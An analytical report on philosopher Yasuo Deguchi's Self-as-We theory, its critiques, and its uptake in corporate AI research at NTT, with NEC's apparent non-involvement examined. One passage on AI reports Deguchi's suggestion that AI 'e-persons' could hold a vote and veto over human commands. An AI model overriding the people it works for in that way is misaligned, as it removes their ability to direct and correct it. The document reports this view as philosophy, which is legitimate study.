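# Yasuo Deguchi's Self-as-We in company AI research: the record for NEC, NTT and Hitachi

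## What Self-as-We says, and why Deguchi works with companies

The Japanese technology companies with documented ties to the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi are NTT, the telecommunications group, and Hitachi, the industrial and electronics group. There is no known public record of a joint project between Deguchi and NEC, the maker of computers and network equipment, though one may still have existed.

Deguchi's thesis, Self-as-We, is that a person's self is a "we" made up of all the people and things that the person's bodily actions depend on. Kyoto University's *Latest Outreach/ Publication* page lists him as professor of philosophy in its Graduate School of Letters. *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life* (2018) presents the idea as a thought experiment. People usually take "we" to mean several "I"s put together, and the experiment supposes instead that "we" is itself the indivisible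 unit of self. Deguchi wanted to revive an East Asian picture of the self with roots in the Buddhist "true self", a topic that Kitaro Nishida and other Kyoto School philosophers had worked on.

Deguchi has since built Self-as-We into a wider programme, the WE-turn, which moves action, self, responsibility, rights, well-being and freedom from the individual to the "we". His 2025 treatise, *The WE-turn of Action*, sets out the programme's foundations. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *Open Philosophy* devoted to his work.

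### From a bicycle ride to the self

A cyclist has to ride properly, but the tyres must also hold and the chain must stay on. The ride also needs roads and traffic signals, and people who look after them. It depends on the people who invented and improved the bicycle, the factories and shops that supplied this one, and enough oxygen, air pressure and gravity. Deguchi calls all of these "agents", whether they act on purpose or only as causes, and he includes people long dead and people who never meant to help. Everything the action needs, and nothing else, makes up a "multi-agent system".

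The example illustrates what Deguchi calls fundamental incapability. Nobody can perform a bodily action alone, and nobody can fully control the other agents that the action depends on. Only the claim about acting alone does any work in the 2025 derivation. Deguchi reserves the claim about control for a later account of how a person becomes aware of being part of a "we". The derivation then runs as follows:

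1. No individual can perform a bodily action alone.
2. The doer of an action is the agent that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. A doer need not be conscious of its own doing, provided that it necessarily includes a conscious member.
4. So the doer of a bodily action is the whole multi-agent system, the "WE".
5. The self is the doer of bodily actions.
6. So the self is the "WE".

Deguchi counts a system as a doer only if it necessarily includes a conscious being. Without this condition, anything that causes effects, such as a typhoon, could be a doer, and "action" would mean no more than "causal activity". He does not attribute consciousness to the system as a whole. His precedent is J. C. R. Licklider, the American computing pioneer who in 1960 described a human and a computer as a single partnership that thinks and processes data, without attributing a mind to the partnership.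 Deguchi also assumes the link between self and doer, which he takes from cognitive science.

The "I" remains as a member of the "We". Deguchi writes the relation as I ∈ WE = Self, and contrasts it with Hegel's, which he renders as I = WE = Self. He extends this view to thinking and deciding, since both need a body, so "I think" becomes "we think". The "I" keeps two privileges in these activities: it alone is always aware of taking part, and it always has a say in the final decision, though never the only say.

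### The step that carries the weight

Almost everyone would agree that a cyclist needs roads and air. This becomes a thesis about the self only with the added premise that a doer must be sufficient for the action as well as necessary. Without that premise, one can accept everything on the bicycle list as necessary and still say that the rider does the riding, helped by those other things.

Deguchi regards the premise as fairly obvious and supports it with the example of sumo. One wrestler cannot do sumo alone; he can only perform "one-person sumo", a comic act. Two wrestlers and a spectator are enough for a bout, but the spectator is not needed. Only the pair is both necessary and sufficient, so the pair is the subject of sumo.

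Two wrestlers are not sufficient for sumo by the standard of the bicycle case, because they also need gravity, oxygen, a ring and the people who devised the sport. If these things count, the subject of sumo is not the pair, and the example no longer supports the premise. If they are only background conditions, so are the cyclist's roads and air, and the rider alone may be the doer after all. The sumo example feels convincing because both men are wrestling, but gravity does not take part in cycling in that way.

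A smaller problem is with the claim that all the necessary agents are together sufficient for an action. Suppose the rider could reach the shop by either of two roads. Neither road is then necessary, so the membership test excludes both, and the remaining agents are not sufficient for the trip. Deguchi could answer that the action is this particular ride on this particular road. But if actions are defined that narrowly, it becomes hard to exclude the spectator from the agents of a sumo bout, since that particular bout had a spectator.

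Deguchi says people resist this conclusion because they mistake the "I" for the whole subject, since it is the one member that is always aware of taking part. That would explain the mistake, but it does not show that people are making one.

Deguchi also invites a gentler reading of the thesis. In the 2018 summary, Deguchi recommended the shift from "I" to "we" on ethical rather than factual grounds, hoping that it might ease the loneliness of seeing oneself as the sole author of one's acts. The 2025 treatise likewise describes the multi-agent system as a guideline for living and takes no position on whether such systems exist as things in their own right. The sumo problem is less serious on this reading, because one judges a guideline by what follows from adopting it. A company can also use a guideline without settling the metaphysics. However, the bicycle then serves only as an illustration,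 which may or may not move the reader, and no longer as a proof.

### Two objections to putting the "we" first

The philosopher Dan Zahavi (2021) argues in *We in Me or Me in We?* against theories that give the community priority over the individual. He does not discuss Deguchi, but much of his argument also applies to Self-as-We. For Zahavi, a "we" is a first-person plural, so its members must experience themselves as belonging to it. People with blood type O are a group but not a "we", because they belong to the group whether or not they know or care about it. It is also a mistake to derive the "I" from the "we", because a "we" presupposes several individuals, each with their own point of view.

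He borrows examples from the psychologist William McDougall. Pilgrims who travel together for fear of robbers cooperate closely, but each pursues only a private end. Crusaders marching on a city identify with their army and experience themselves as part of it. Only the crusaders are a "we" in the full sense, and a cyclist, a road and a dead inventor are even less of a "we" than the pilgrims.

Zahavi also argues that although infants have their first experiences in the company of others, this does not show that the company makes those experiences possible, let alone that it is part of them. He adds that people feel a headache as their own from the start, without first noticing a pain and then wondering whose it is. He concludes that some minimal self must exist before any "we" can form.

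Deguchi has a partial answer. He keeps the "I" within the group, because a system with no "I" in it would be a "THEY", so the "I" and the "We" need each other. He also gives pain a central place, describing an "aching me" that evolved because it helps an animal escape harm. But he calls the sharp singleness of this "me" a natural illusion that hides an underlying plurality, whereas Zahavi takes the first-person character of experience as basic. Mutual dependence would not satisfy Zahavi either, because he thinks one can be aware of oneself as an embodied agent without any sense of a "we".

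The treatise has no real reply on felt membership, since Deguchi leaves the subject for later. Part of the dispute is over a word, and he could call his system something else. But the same difficulty affects his claim that even a person without friends or family is never truly alone, because a "WE" surrounds everyone who acts. Being supported by gravity and the road network is no comfort to a lonely person unless they also feel part of something, which is the experience of belonging that Zahavi asks for.

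The other objection is political. One response in the *Open Philosophy* issue argues that the "WE" can become totalitarian, hostile to outsiders and oppressive to its own members. Deguchi's remedy is a moral duty on every member to make the "WE" better. This may make matters worse, because the duty seems to fall on the victims of a bad "WE" as well as on those who run it. For example, a man who beats his wife could tell her that she shares the responsibility for improving the household.

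The treatise postpones ethics, apart from insisting that the "I" remains indispensable. Deguchi replies more fully in *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between people and AI"), a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry, where he accepts that there are bad "WEs" and explains what makes them bad. In a "center-occupied" WE, some members occupy the center and make the rest serve their interests and values. Examples are a dictatorship and a society that serves only humans. In a good, "empty-centered" WE, nobody may occupy the center. He treats coercive power as an evil to keep to a minimum. When someone is about to violate another person's rights, Deguchi would rather other members calm them through what he calls mutual grooming, such as kind words, shared meals and singing together.

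This answers the charge that Self-as-We has no way to condemn domination, but not the point about victims. Deguchi scales a member's duties by whether they have moral awareness and will, and a victim has both. He also argues, as the critics fear, that people subjected to power are indispensable members of the "WE" that exercises it. This follows from the bicycle reasoning, in which everything necessary for an act is part of the doer.

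A related difficulty is where a "WE" ends. In the treatise, Deguchi first calls it simple to decide who belongs, but later says that every such system has a boundary that nobody can clearly locate. That may be tolerable in an outlook on life, but anyone who wants to assign responsibility after an accident would need a clearer boundary.

### What follows for AI

Beyond job losses, Deguchi worries that AI could cause "human unemployment", his term for people losing their sense of being irreplaceable if machines overtook human intelligence. An early version of this argument appears in *生きるための哲学* ("Philosophy for living"), slides he prepared for the Science Council of Japan in 2020. He argues there that much of Western philosophy bases human dignity on what people can do. But every human ability is finite, so something could in principle exceed it. In his view, machines have already overtaken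 people in one function after another, and intelligence is the last stronghold.

Deguchi responds by basing human worth on incapability instead of capability. He argues that nobody can even lift a finger alone, and that no advance in AI will change that. Because people are incapable of acting alone, they always belong to a "we" that would not be a "we" without them, and this makes them irreplaceable. In the ministry slides, he describes the resulting self-esteem as immune to the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intellect.

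This basis for worth is immune, but thin. The same slides extend fundamental incapability to robots, AI and the "WE" itself, and the bicycle is as necessary to the ride as the rider is. So being needed in this sense does not set people apart from machines. It also does little for someone whose place another person could take, since any conscious rider would turn the system into a "WE". Deguchi might accept both points, because he wants people to stop looking for worth in superiority. But a displaced radiologist or translator might not find being needed in this sense a satisfying substitute.

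Perhaps for that reason he adds an argument that does give people a task. Since the nineteenth century physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light by several methods, and the results have differed. Each method has an error that can't be detected with that method alone, so the remedy is to use many different methods and in effect average the results. Deguchi applies this to knowledge in general. Humans may stick too closely to their own perspective, while current AI may average things out too much, and each can help to cancel the other's bias. This can work even if people are no better than AI, as long as they differ from it.

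The argument holds up to a point. Deguchi treats the biases as independent random errors, in which case the best average weights each source by the inverse square of its typical error. A human judgement with errors ten times as large as the machine's would get about one per cent of the weight. Human judgement would always contribute something, but it could be too little for anyone to pay for. It is also doubtful that the biases are independent, since AI learns from what people have written. Deguchi sees this danger, and he rejects defining AI by its likeness to humans, a tradition he traces to Alan Turing.

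For a "we" that includes AI, Deguchi proposes a fellowship model, in which members show consideration for one another. He rejects what he calls the master-slave model, in which AI exists only to serve human interests, and its reverse, in which people serve AI. His candidates for fellowship include the "e-person" (*e-hito* in Japanese), an AI, robot or avatar that behaves as if it had personhood. A Kyoto University project description uses the English label "e-Human" and describes fellowship as equal companionship.

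Deguchi arranges the members of a "we" like tree rings. Those nearer the middle receive more moral consideration, and their interests take priority in a conflict. At present only humans occupy the innermost ring. Today's AI is in the outermost ring, with other artefacts and stones, and would move inward only if it became an active moral agent. For now, it has a right not to be scrapped without a special reason, such as damage beyond repair or harm to society. An AI that goes wrong can lose this right, which gives Deguchi a way to punish machines without making them able to feel pain. Elsewhere he has gone further, suggesting that e-persons could have a vote and a veto over human commands.

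Deguchi wants humans to keep the final say over their own decisions. They may reach those decisions jointly with an AI, but not if the AI has brainwashed them or made them dependent on it. He also wants designers to make AI that blocks its own use for dictatorship or social inequality. He objects to systems that confine users to conversation with a machine, and would prefer an AI that sometimes tells the user to ask another person directly, which developers could already build.

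The general standard is harder to apply. In *“WE-Turn” of Freedom to “WE-Standard” for Ethics of AI and Robots*, Deguchi contrasts his view with a rule he attributes to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, that artefacts must not violate the autonomy of individual humans. Deguchi wants robots and AI to work with people towards a better, "softened" WE. Verbeek's rule at least identifies whose freedom is at stake. To show that a product had softened a "we", an engineer would need to know which "we" was meant and how to measure the change.

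### Why a philosopher would want industrial partners

In the Science Council slides, Deguchi argues that philosophy and industry can each supply something the other lacks, and he calls this exchange a "twin version-up". He says that science explains and predicts how things are, while the humanities should propose how people ought to live. Such proposals require a broad view of the facts and the courage to make them, and he thinks philosophers lost both in the later twentieth century. English-language analytic philosophers became absorbed in puzzles, the continental tradition turned to historical texts, and French postmodernists took criticism so far that they had no basis left for proposals of their own. He argues that working on real problems with companies, public authorities and citizens would force philosophers to make proposals again. Industry matters in particular because it brings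 new technology into society.

Companies would gain concepts. Critics often fault Japanese firms for weak product concepts, and Deguchi traces this weakness to values, which he considers part of any concept. A new technology, especially IT infrastructure, amounts to a proposal about how to live, even if its makers have not thought about it. Firms facing a shrinking home market also need to expand in Asia, and Japanese scholars can offer them 150 years of research on local ethics and world views. Since Japanese manufacturers struggle to match emerging economies on price, they could compete on social and cultural value, as fair-trade goods do.

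Deguchi offers no example of a product that philosophy had improved, so in 2020 this was still a proposal. He writes that the joint work should serve a better society beyond the interests of any one partner, but one benefit he promises companies is help in turning social value into profit. He does not explain what a philosopher should do when a company's profit conflicts with the good of society.

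## NEC: what links it to Deguchi and what does not

Deguchi put this case to industry at a public forum of the Science Council of Japan on 20 September 2020, where Katsumi Emura of NEC was a panellist. No other contact between Deguchi and the company has been found. Searches for Deguchi's name alongside NEC's press releases, its think tank (the Institute for International Socio-Economic Studies) and its online event, NEC Visionary Week, found no page that links the two and no NEC document that cites Self-as-We.

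Such searches can miss links between NEC and Deguchi. NEC (2022) streamed 84 sessions during Visionary Week 2022 alone, and a search might not find the name of a guest speaker in one of them. NEC could also support Deguchi's work without announcing it. The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which Deguchi and NTT founded in 2023, has many corporate supporting members. Congrès (2026), the company that ran the institute's first conference, mentions these members in *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025* but doesn't name them. NEC may be one, though a supporting membership would be a much weaker link than joint research on Self-as-We.

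NEC also has an indirect link to Deguchi. Its chief technology officer, Motoo Nishihara, is listed on the *Advisory Board* page of Keio University's X Dignity Center, as is NTT's chairman, Jun Sawada, who co-chairs the Kyoto institute with Deguchi. Deguchi is not on the Keio board, and the fact that Nishihara and Sawada both are is not evidence of what NEC does with Deguchi's ideas.

### The 2020 forum

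The Science Council called the forum *生きる意味* ("The meaning of living") and asked what universities and companies should aim for together after the pandemic. Its report on the event gives an audience of 33 in the hall and 313 online. According to the programme, Deguchi gave the second of four lectures but was not on the panel that followed, which included Emura. The six people who planned the event included the presidents of Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo, but not Deguchi or anyone from NEC.

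Emura's career explains the invitation well enough. He joined NEC in 1982 to research optical communications and became its chief technology officer in 2016. In 2019 he became an NEC Fellow, a senior technical post. A career summary from 2021 also lists him as an associate member of the Science Council.

Tadamichi Koiwai, who covered the forum for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes no exchange between Emura and Deguchi. According to Koiwai, Emura stressed NEC's change from a manufacturer into a company that creates social value. Emura gave NEC's joint research with the University of Tokyo as an example and said that partners in such work need to share a vision.

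### How the two presentations compare

Both men's slides are on the Science Council's website. Deguchi presents the argument from incapability in his, but does not name any company or use the term Self-as-We. Emura's two slides do not mention Self-as-We either. They are dated the day of the forum, so he had presumably finished them before he heard Deguchi speak.

Emura's first point about people and technology is that people remain the *shutai* (主体), while technology develops their individuality and extends their functions. *Shutai* means a subject or main agent, a role that Self-as-We moves from the individual to the "we". In his slides, however, Deguchi wrote only that the "we", which includes ecosystems as well as people, supports the "I" in its bodily actions, not that the "we" itself acts.

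Emura and Deguchi disagree less than they seem to, because Emura was putting people ahead of technology, while Deguchi was asking whether a person can act alone. The Japanese word for "person" in Emura's slide can also be plural, so it could cover people acting together. But they do disagree about tools. Deguchi counts the bicycle as part of the agent that does the riding, whereas Emura treats technology as something outside the agent that extends its reach.

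NEC and Deguchi differ more on functions. Deguchi blames human unemployment partly on a Western habit of treating a person as a bundle of functions. Philosophers disagreed over which function leads. Descartes and Kant chose intellect, Hume and Heidegger chose emotion, and Schopenhauer and Nietzsche chose the will. Deguchi thinks the habit persists in Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and others who point to how abilities are localised in the brain.

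Extending people's functions, as Emura proposed, would not remove Deguchi's worry, since a machine could surpass an extended function too. Deguchi also denies that technology can turn the most basic kind of incapability into capability. He wants people to accept this incapability in one another, and finds a precedent in what he calls the East Asian lineage of the "holy fool". His examples include the muddled fool of the *Laozi*, a bodhisattva in the Lotus Sutra, and Dekunobō, the good-for-nothing whom the writer Kenji Miyazawa admired.

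However, Emura makes no claim about what gives people their worth. A company can sell hearing aids without believing that human dignity depends on hearing, and Deguchi's argument gives no reason to object to them. The two positions would conflict only if NEC promised that AI would keep people valuable by making them more capable.

Emura and Deguchi also had different hopes for society. Emura wanted to reconcile economic growth with sustainability through digital transformation, while Deguchi wanted to end what he called the single rule of efficiency. Deguchi proposed remote work to free time for other people, and a "mixed-life" (*konsei*) society in which very different people live in close physical contact. He recommended this in September 2020, deliberately using the pandemic vocabulary for the contact that everyone was supposed to avoid.

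Emura and Deguchi both thought that industry should start from values. Emura also wanted technology to take account of ecosystems and people's inner lives, which is the nearest he came to Deguchi's "we". But the forum was about the values that universities and industry should pursue together, so speakers were likely to discuss values anyway. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that either man influenced the other.

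### Where NEC's "human-centered" wording comes from

NEC often describes its approach to AI as human-centered. NEC's *AI Governance*, for example, puts "human-centric values" next to respect for human rights. This language has a simpler explanation than the influence of Deguchi, who writes about human dignity in the age of AI.

The phrase belongs to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's vision of a human-centered society that merges digital and physical space. The vision comes from the national science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020, which predates Deguchi's 2018 summary of Self-as-We. *Creating a human-centered society* (Emura, 2019), a talk about data and AI given some twenty months before the forum, is based on Society 5.0. NEC also took part in a government council on principles for human-centered AI, as NEC's Daisuke Tokushima (2022) told the economy ministry in *NECのAIガバナンスの取り組み*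 ("NEC's AI governance initiatives").

Deguchi is an unlikely source for the phrase "human-centered", which if anything sets NEC apart from him. One of his examples of a bad, "center-occupied" WE is a society that serves only humans. Izumi Kobayashi, a business leader who helped plan the forum, said from the floor that the phrase had bothered her because society's problems include those of nature. She asked for help from the humanities in working out what Society 5.0 meant by it.

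NEC's actual rules concern the rights of individuals. It set up a specialist digital trust division in October 2018 and issued its AI and human rights principles on 2 April 2019. In announcing them, in *Even greater prioritisation of privacy and human rights* (2019), NEC said they would guide employees to give priority to privacy and human rights at every stage of its business. Yasunori Mochizuki, another NEC Fellow, listed seven principles in slides from 2022:

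- fairness
- privacy
- transparency
- responsibility to explain
- proper use
- the development of AI and of people with the skills to work on it
- dialogue with the various groups affected

The digital trust division also deals with matters on which the law is still unclear, and with changes in what the public will accept.

The harms NEC wants to prevent fit this approach. *人権尊重に向けたNECのAIガバナンスの取り組み* ("NEC's AI governance initiatives for respecting human rights"), by Matsubara, Tokushima and Shimamura in NEC's technical journal, lists sex or race discrimination by a lender or employer, the tracking of people's habits without their consent, and a state's abuse of surveillance as examples. The paper adds that good governance also helps a business by protecting its reputation and keeping it from missing opportunities through too much caution.

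Each of their examples involves a particular person whose rights someone has violated. Deguchi's WE-turn moves rights from the individual to the "we", so he would have to explain how that person can still have a complaint against other members. NEC does not need Self-as-We to justify any of its seven principles, but it could adopt some of his ideas alongside them, for instance by asking whom a face-recognition system brings together and who ends up at the center.

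### NEC's "will-resonance society"

One of NEC's own ideas, the "will-resonance society" (意志共鳴型社会), sounds more like Deguchi's. It came out of the company's Future Creation Conference, which began in 2017 and imagined life in 2050, after AI had surpassed human abilities. In this society, people discover their own potential and take on small challenges with companions from other times and places. These efforts then link up to create a larger future.

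The organisers thought the internet had connected people without helping them understand one another, and pointed to filter bubbles and online abuse. They proposed an "Experience Net", a network built on shared experience, so that people could understand each other's context. Emura's slides have a similar line about moving "from information to experience". According to the session announcement, the conference discussed the idea on 9 February 2021 with three Osaka University scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

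Deguchi and the conference both started from the singularity and proposed human connection in response. However, the NEC version begins with separate individuals, each with a will, who then find one another. This treats the "we" as several "I"s put together, a picture that Deguchi asks people to give up in his 2018 thought experiment. A person can belong to his "WE" just by moving a finger, without needing to resonate with anyone.

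NEC's "we" meets Zahavi's standard better, because its members know about one another and care about what they are doing together. It would also help a lonely person more, if they found companions. But it offers nothing to someone who finds none, who is the person Deguchi most wants to reassure.

### The university partnerships that NEC does document

NEC's longest partnership on the ethics of AI is with the University of Tokyo. The two formed an AI alliance in 2016 and began joint research on risk-management training in 2021. On 17 March 2026, NEC announced a broader agreement and a new NEC-UTokyo Lab (NEC, 2026). The lab will discuss with a range of interested groups which questions matter, run a programme to put ideas into practice, and train people.

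In the Japanese version of the announcement, the partners say they want to work not only on engineering but also on changes to the law, ethical and social norms, and research that crosses the sciences and humanities. They also speak of people and AI living together and flourishing (共生). Of all NEC's public language, this comes closest to Deguchi's fellowship model. But the announcement does not specify whether AI should be a companion with some moral standing or a tool that people can trust.

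NEC's partnership with Osaka University is narrower and concerns face recognition. On 12 September 2022 the two announced joint research with the university's ELSI centre, which studies the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology. The researchers were to identify the issues that arise as face recognition spreads and propose responses, so that companies use it properly. The partners wanted to go beyond legal compliance and consider users' differing ethical views, and they described the project as the first of its kind in the industry.

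NEC also has a link with Kyoto University, having taken part in its 2018 business informatics course. That course is unrelated to Deguchi's work, so the link is not evidence of a collaboration on Self-as-We.

These partnerships make the lack of any announcement about Deguchi stronger evidence that NEC did not work with him. NEC publicised a project on the ethics of a single technology, so it would probably have publicised research with one of Japan's best-known philosophers. The inference is weaker for small or confidential work. In 2022 Tokushima listed NEC's academic partners as "the University of Tokyo, Keio University and others", and even a longer list might have left out a philosopher whom NEC consulted occasionally.

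### A probable confusion with NTT

A claim that NEC has applied Self-as-We to AI would fit NTT much better. NTT (2023) announced the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy as its own initiative, and Junji Watanabe of NTT and others worked with Deguchi on a questionnaire that measures how far people see themselves as a "we". Someone could have confused the two companies, since both are Japanese technology companies with three-letter names and long histories in telecommunications.

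Vague publicity may have added to the confusion. In March 2023 Deguchi opened an online seminar on philosophy and business. The flyer advertised Kyoto University's joint research in philosophy with "one of the world's leading" general electrical manufacturers, a telecommunications company and an asset manager, but named none of them. Hitachi and NTT fit the first two descriptions, but a reader who knew NEC as a maker of computers and network equipment could have guessed NEC for either. No document confirms that anyone made this mistake.

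## NTT: joint research on digital twins, well-being and AI ethics

NTT and Kyoto University began their joint research on Self-as-We in November 2019, according to a joint release, Kyoto University's *With コロナ時代の個人と社会の在り方を捉える性格特性尺度を創出* (2020) ("Creating a personality scale for individuals and society in the COVID era"). The release announced the project's first result, a questionnaire on how people see themselves within a team.

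The partners wanted a new world view for IOWN (Innovative Optical and Wireless Network), NTT's plan for a communications infrastructure based on optical technology. Scholars would rethink human values, starting from Self-as-We, and NTT would draw on their conclusions when considering the network's technical problems. The partners assumed IOWN's technical progress from the start, so philosophers could influence how NTT built the network but had no obvious way to argue against building it.

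Deguchi has worked with researchers from several NTT laboratories, including Junji Watanabe, who studies touch and well-being. Takuro Onishi, an associate professor at Kyoto, joined him for the work on digital twins. The collaboration was still active in June 2024, when Ashikaga, Yokoyama and colleagues presented *A Study of a Scale to Measure "Motivation" Formation*, co-authored with Deguchi, at a design conference.

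NEC also took part in IOWN. In June 2020, it formed a capital and business alliance with NTT to develop base stations, optical circuits and other devices for the project. That November, Jun Sawada, then NTT's president, included a message from NEC's president in a speech (Sawada, *Report on the NTT R&D Forum 2020*). The message is about hardware and does not mention philosophy, but NEC was helping to build the network that Deguchi's research was supposed to guide. Someone could have come to associate him with NEC for that reason too.

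### Another Me

A digital twin is a computer model that reproduces a real thing from data about it. NTT's Another Me project aims to make a digital twin of a person that reproduces their values and knowledge as well as their face, voice and movements. The twin would act on its own as the person would, for example by making friends online. It would then report back vividly enough for the person to feel that they had gained from the experience. In the 2020 speech, Sawada gave 2035 as the target for the research.

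People may fear that others will use a human digital twin to exploit their inner lives, or that the twin will replace them. In *Human Digital Twins for Well-being*, Fukayama, Eitoku and colleagues (2022) respond with the rule that a twin should help its original connect with others, not substitute for them. They call this idea "similar to" Self-as-We and name Deguchi as their joint research partner. On their account, the "we" that a person belongs to changes with each goal and activity, and a twin that understands someone deeply can connect them with other people and so help them find a new self.

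"Similar to" suggests that NTT noticed a likeness between its rule and Deguchi's theory, rather than deriving one from the other. The theory could still have influenced the rule, since the joint research began three years before the article. But the rule doesn't follow from Self-as-We. Suppose a twin befriends a stranger while its original is asleep. The original supplied the personality that the twin imitates, and so belongs to the "we" that made the friend, just as the inventor of the bicycle belongs to the "we" of every ride. By the same reasoning, someone whose twin had taken over their entire social life would still belong to the "we". Ruling out such a takeover requires a further premise, that people should take part more fully in their own lives. Fukayama and colleagues get this premise from a concern for dignity and irreplaceability, which Deguchi shares.

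The philosophers seem to have contributed more to a second question, how a twin should relate to its original. After what Fukayama and colleagues describe as many discussions, the joint team settled on two measures:

- **Functional I** is how closely the twin's abilities and limits match the person's. The twin needs this likeness to act on the person's behalf.
- **Indexical I** is how far the person senses "I'm in this now" when they encounter the twin. It depends on "connectedness", the feeling of sharing time, places and experiences with the twin, and on "ownness", the feeling that the twin is part of oneself because each is informed of what the other does.

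Self-as-We matters for the second measure. If the person and the twin together make up a self, the person can feel present in what the twin does through a sense of acting alongside it. NTT wants to increase both measures.

Ownness is specific enough to guide an engineer, who could make the twin report everything it had done. However, a twin that scored well on both measures could still replace the person it represents. The more closely it matches someone's abilities, the easier it is for an employer to use the twin instead, and the displaced worker might still feel connected to it. The concept shaped how NTT describes a good twin, but Fukayama and colleagues do not report adding or dropping any feature because of it.

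The article also covers Mind-to-Mind Communication, a project to help people with different sensibilities understand one another. NTT was building prototypes for workplaces that include people with mental disabilities, and had begun to study professional shogi players and racing teams. The article presents Mind-to-Mind Communication and Another Me as ways of connecting people, but applies Self-as-We in detail only to Another Me.

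In another case, the concept seems to have come before the design. Researchers from NTT and Kyoto University used Self-as-We to study the ethical requirements for a "digital social capital platform" in *Self-as-We自己観に基づくデジタルソーシャルキャピタル基盤の倫理要件に関する検討* (2022). There is no sign that NTT turned these requirements into rules for a product.

### Measuring a "we"

NTT's largest use of Self-as-We is in research on what it calls social well-being. Miyamoto, Nakajima and colleagues (2022), in *Social Well-being*, define this as connections that let individual autonomy and collective harmony coexist. They begin with a survey of 116 countries in which Japan ranked fifth for feeling that one's work improved others' lives, but 95th for enjoying one's job. They conclude that Japanese people tend to sacrifice their own happiness to the group.

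NTT's *What is Social Well-being?* gives the example of a football team. A stern coach can make a team look united while the players are miserable, and players who each train as they please may be happy but play badly together. NTT prefers a team whose players set their own goals, propose training routines and ask the coach for advice. It credits Deguchi with the idea behind this preference, and explains that someone experiences Self-as-We when they treat the team's success or failure as their own.

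This changes Deguchi's thesis that a cyclist belongs to a "we" whatever the cyclist feels. NTT describes an attitude that people can have to different degrees, which makes the idea measurable. The change also brings NTT closer to Zahavi's view that membership has to be felt.

The first questionnaire, by Deguchi and four NTT researchers, has 22 statements that people rate from one to seven. Fourteen are about teams of five to ten people and cover, for example, feeling joy at the team's success or thinking that a team can hold together without a leader. The other eight are about what the researchers call transcendence, such as a sense of being kept alive by other people or things, or of being part of the same world as nature.

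The researchers recruited 559 people online and analysed the answers of 516, after dropping those who had given the same answer to every question. They had designed the team statements to capture seven aspects of Self-as-We, but the answers fell into only two groups. One, "we" orientation, is mostly about contributing to a team and caring how well it does. The other, "I" orientation, includes feeling both self-directed and made to follow the team's will. Two statements meant to measure solidarity ended up in different groups.

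People answered consistently within each group. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for "we" orientation, 0.70 for "I" orientation and 0.83 for transcendence. This consistency does not show that the scale measures Deguchi's idea, because a person who firmly believes in separate selves can still be upset when their team loses.

### What the surveys found

Deguchi, Watanabe and Aiko Murata of NTT studied depression in the same 559 people during Japan's first COVID-19 state of emergency. In June 2020 the participants answered a standard 20-question survey, scored from 0 to 60, about how they had felt during the emergency. About 46 per cent scored 16 or more, a common threshold for possible depression.

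Among the 364 people who took part in team activities, each extra point of "we" orientation went with a depression score 1.74 points lower, after adjustment for age, sex, marriage and perceived social standing. For comparison, married people in the whole sample scored about 2.2 points lower than unmarried people. The researchers say they cannot determine the direction of causation, since depressed people may withdraw from others.

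The statistical evidence for this result is also weak. The researchers tested three scores in each of two groups, and only this result was significant (p = 0.019). It would not remain significant after the standard correction for six tests. The researchers also seem to have kept the 43 people whom the earlier study had dropped for giving identical answers.

The other five tests matter more for Deguchi's philosophy. The transcendence statements, which come closest to his idea of the "we", showed no link with depression. Among the 195 people who had no team activities, who are nearer to the lonely people Deguchi hopes to comfort, none of the three scores was linked with depression. This group is small enough that a weak effect could have been missed, but so far a sense of "we" has been linked with better mental health only in people who already have a team.

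A much larger survey covered NTT's own staff. *共同行為の場を評価する Self-as-We尺度の開発* ("Developing a Self-as-We scale to evaluate settings for joint action"), by Toda, Yokoyama and colleagues, had presented a version of the scale for rating a workplace instead of a person. Tsuchiya, Akahori and colleagues adapted its seven statements for a company questionnaire in December 2022, as reported in *働く場に対するSelf-as-We評価と従業員の属性の関係* ("Self-as-We ratings of the workplace and employee attributes"). About 150,000 employees replied, and the researchers analysed 81,622 of the replies.

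The average rating was 3.69 out of 5. Ratings differed more by rank than by sex, age, time in the post, working hours or remote work, though the differences were fairly small. Ordinary staff averaged 3.65, managers 3.83, and executives and heads of organisations 3.99. Employees agreed least with the statement that their team could work well without anyone taking the lead, which averaged 3.03.

In the first scale paper, Deguchi and the NTT researchers suggested that Self-as-We could soften hierarchies, because high and low members are equally part of the "we". They called this the "anarchism effect". The staff survey does not test that prediction, since nobody compared teams before and after they adopted the idea, but in this company the people with the most power were the most likely to see a "we". Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that this is because senior people need an overview of the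 team, and that people who already think this way may be more likely to be promoted. Another possible explanation, based on Deguchi's worry about "center-occupied" groups, is that a "we" feels most real to those whose interests it serves. Staff may also have rated their workplaces generously because the survey came from their employer.

### The workshop and the cards

NTT also uses the scale as a guide in its Self-as-We Workshop. According to NTT's *Support tools*, some people put a team's goals first and others prefer independence. The workshop aims to help participants understand Self-as-We and give them ideas for working together better.

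The well-being cards are a separate tool that prompts people to think about and discuss what matters for their own well-being. NTT has developed technology that uses the cards to display and share a group's values, and recommends it for team building and generating ideas. NTT is the only source for the claim that these tools improve teamwork and consensus, and it gives no supporting figures.

Watanabe has since taken the well-being research into schools. In one exercise, described in the NTT interview *Well-being Competency in Learning, Work, and Research Settings* (2026), a class chooses each morning which kind of well-being to put first that day, from the categories "I", "We", "Society" and "Universe", and records it on a calendar. Watanabe does not mention Deguchi or Self-as-We in the interview. "We" there means the people close to oneself, which is nearer to everyday usage than to Deguchi's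 thesis, although the exercise may work just as well without that thesis.

### The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy

The institute that NTT and Deguchi founded in July 2023 has a broader purpose than Self-as-We. NTT wanted it to reconcile Western, Japanese and East Asian ideas and to propose values that could guide the use of technology over the long term. *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy established by NTT* (2023), a news report translated by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, adds that the values are meant to guide companies in Japan and abroad.

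The founders describe their goal as a "paraconsistent" world. The word comes from logic, where a paraconsistent system can contain a contradiction without every other statement following from it. NTT uses it to describe a society in which conflicting values can coexist. Deguchi became the institute's director. Its first associate directors were Graham Priest, a philosopher known for his work on paraconsistent logic, and Jay Garfield, who works on Buddhist philosophy. Markus Gabriel of the University of Bonn is now the senior global adviser.

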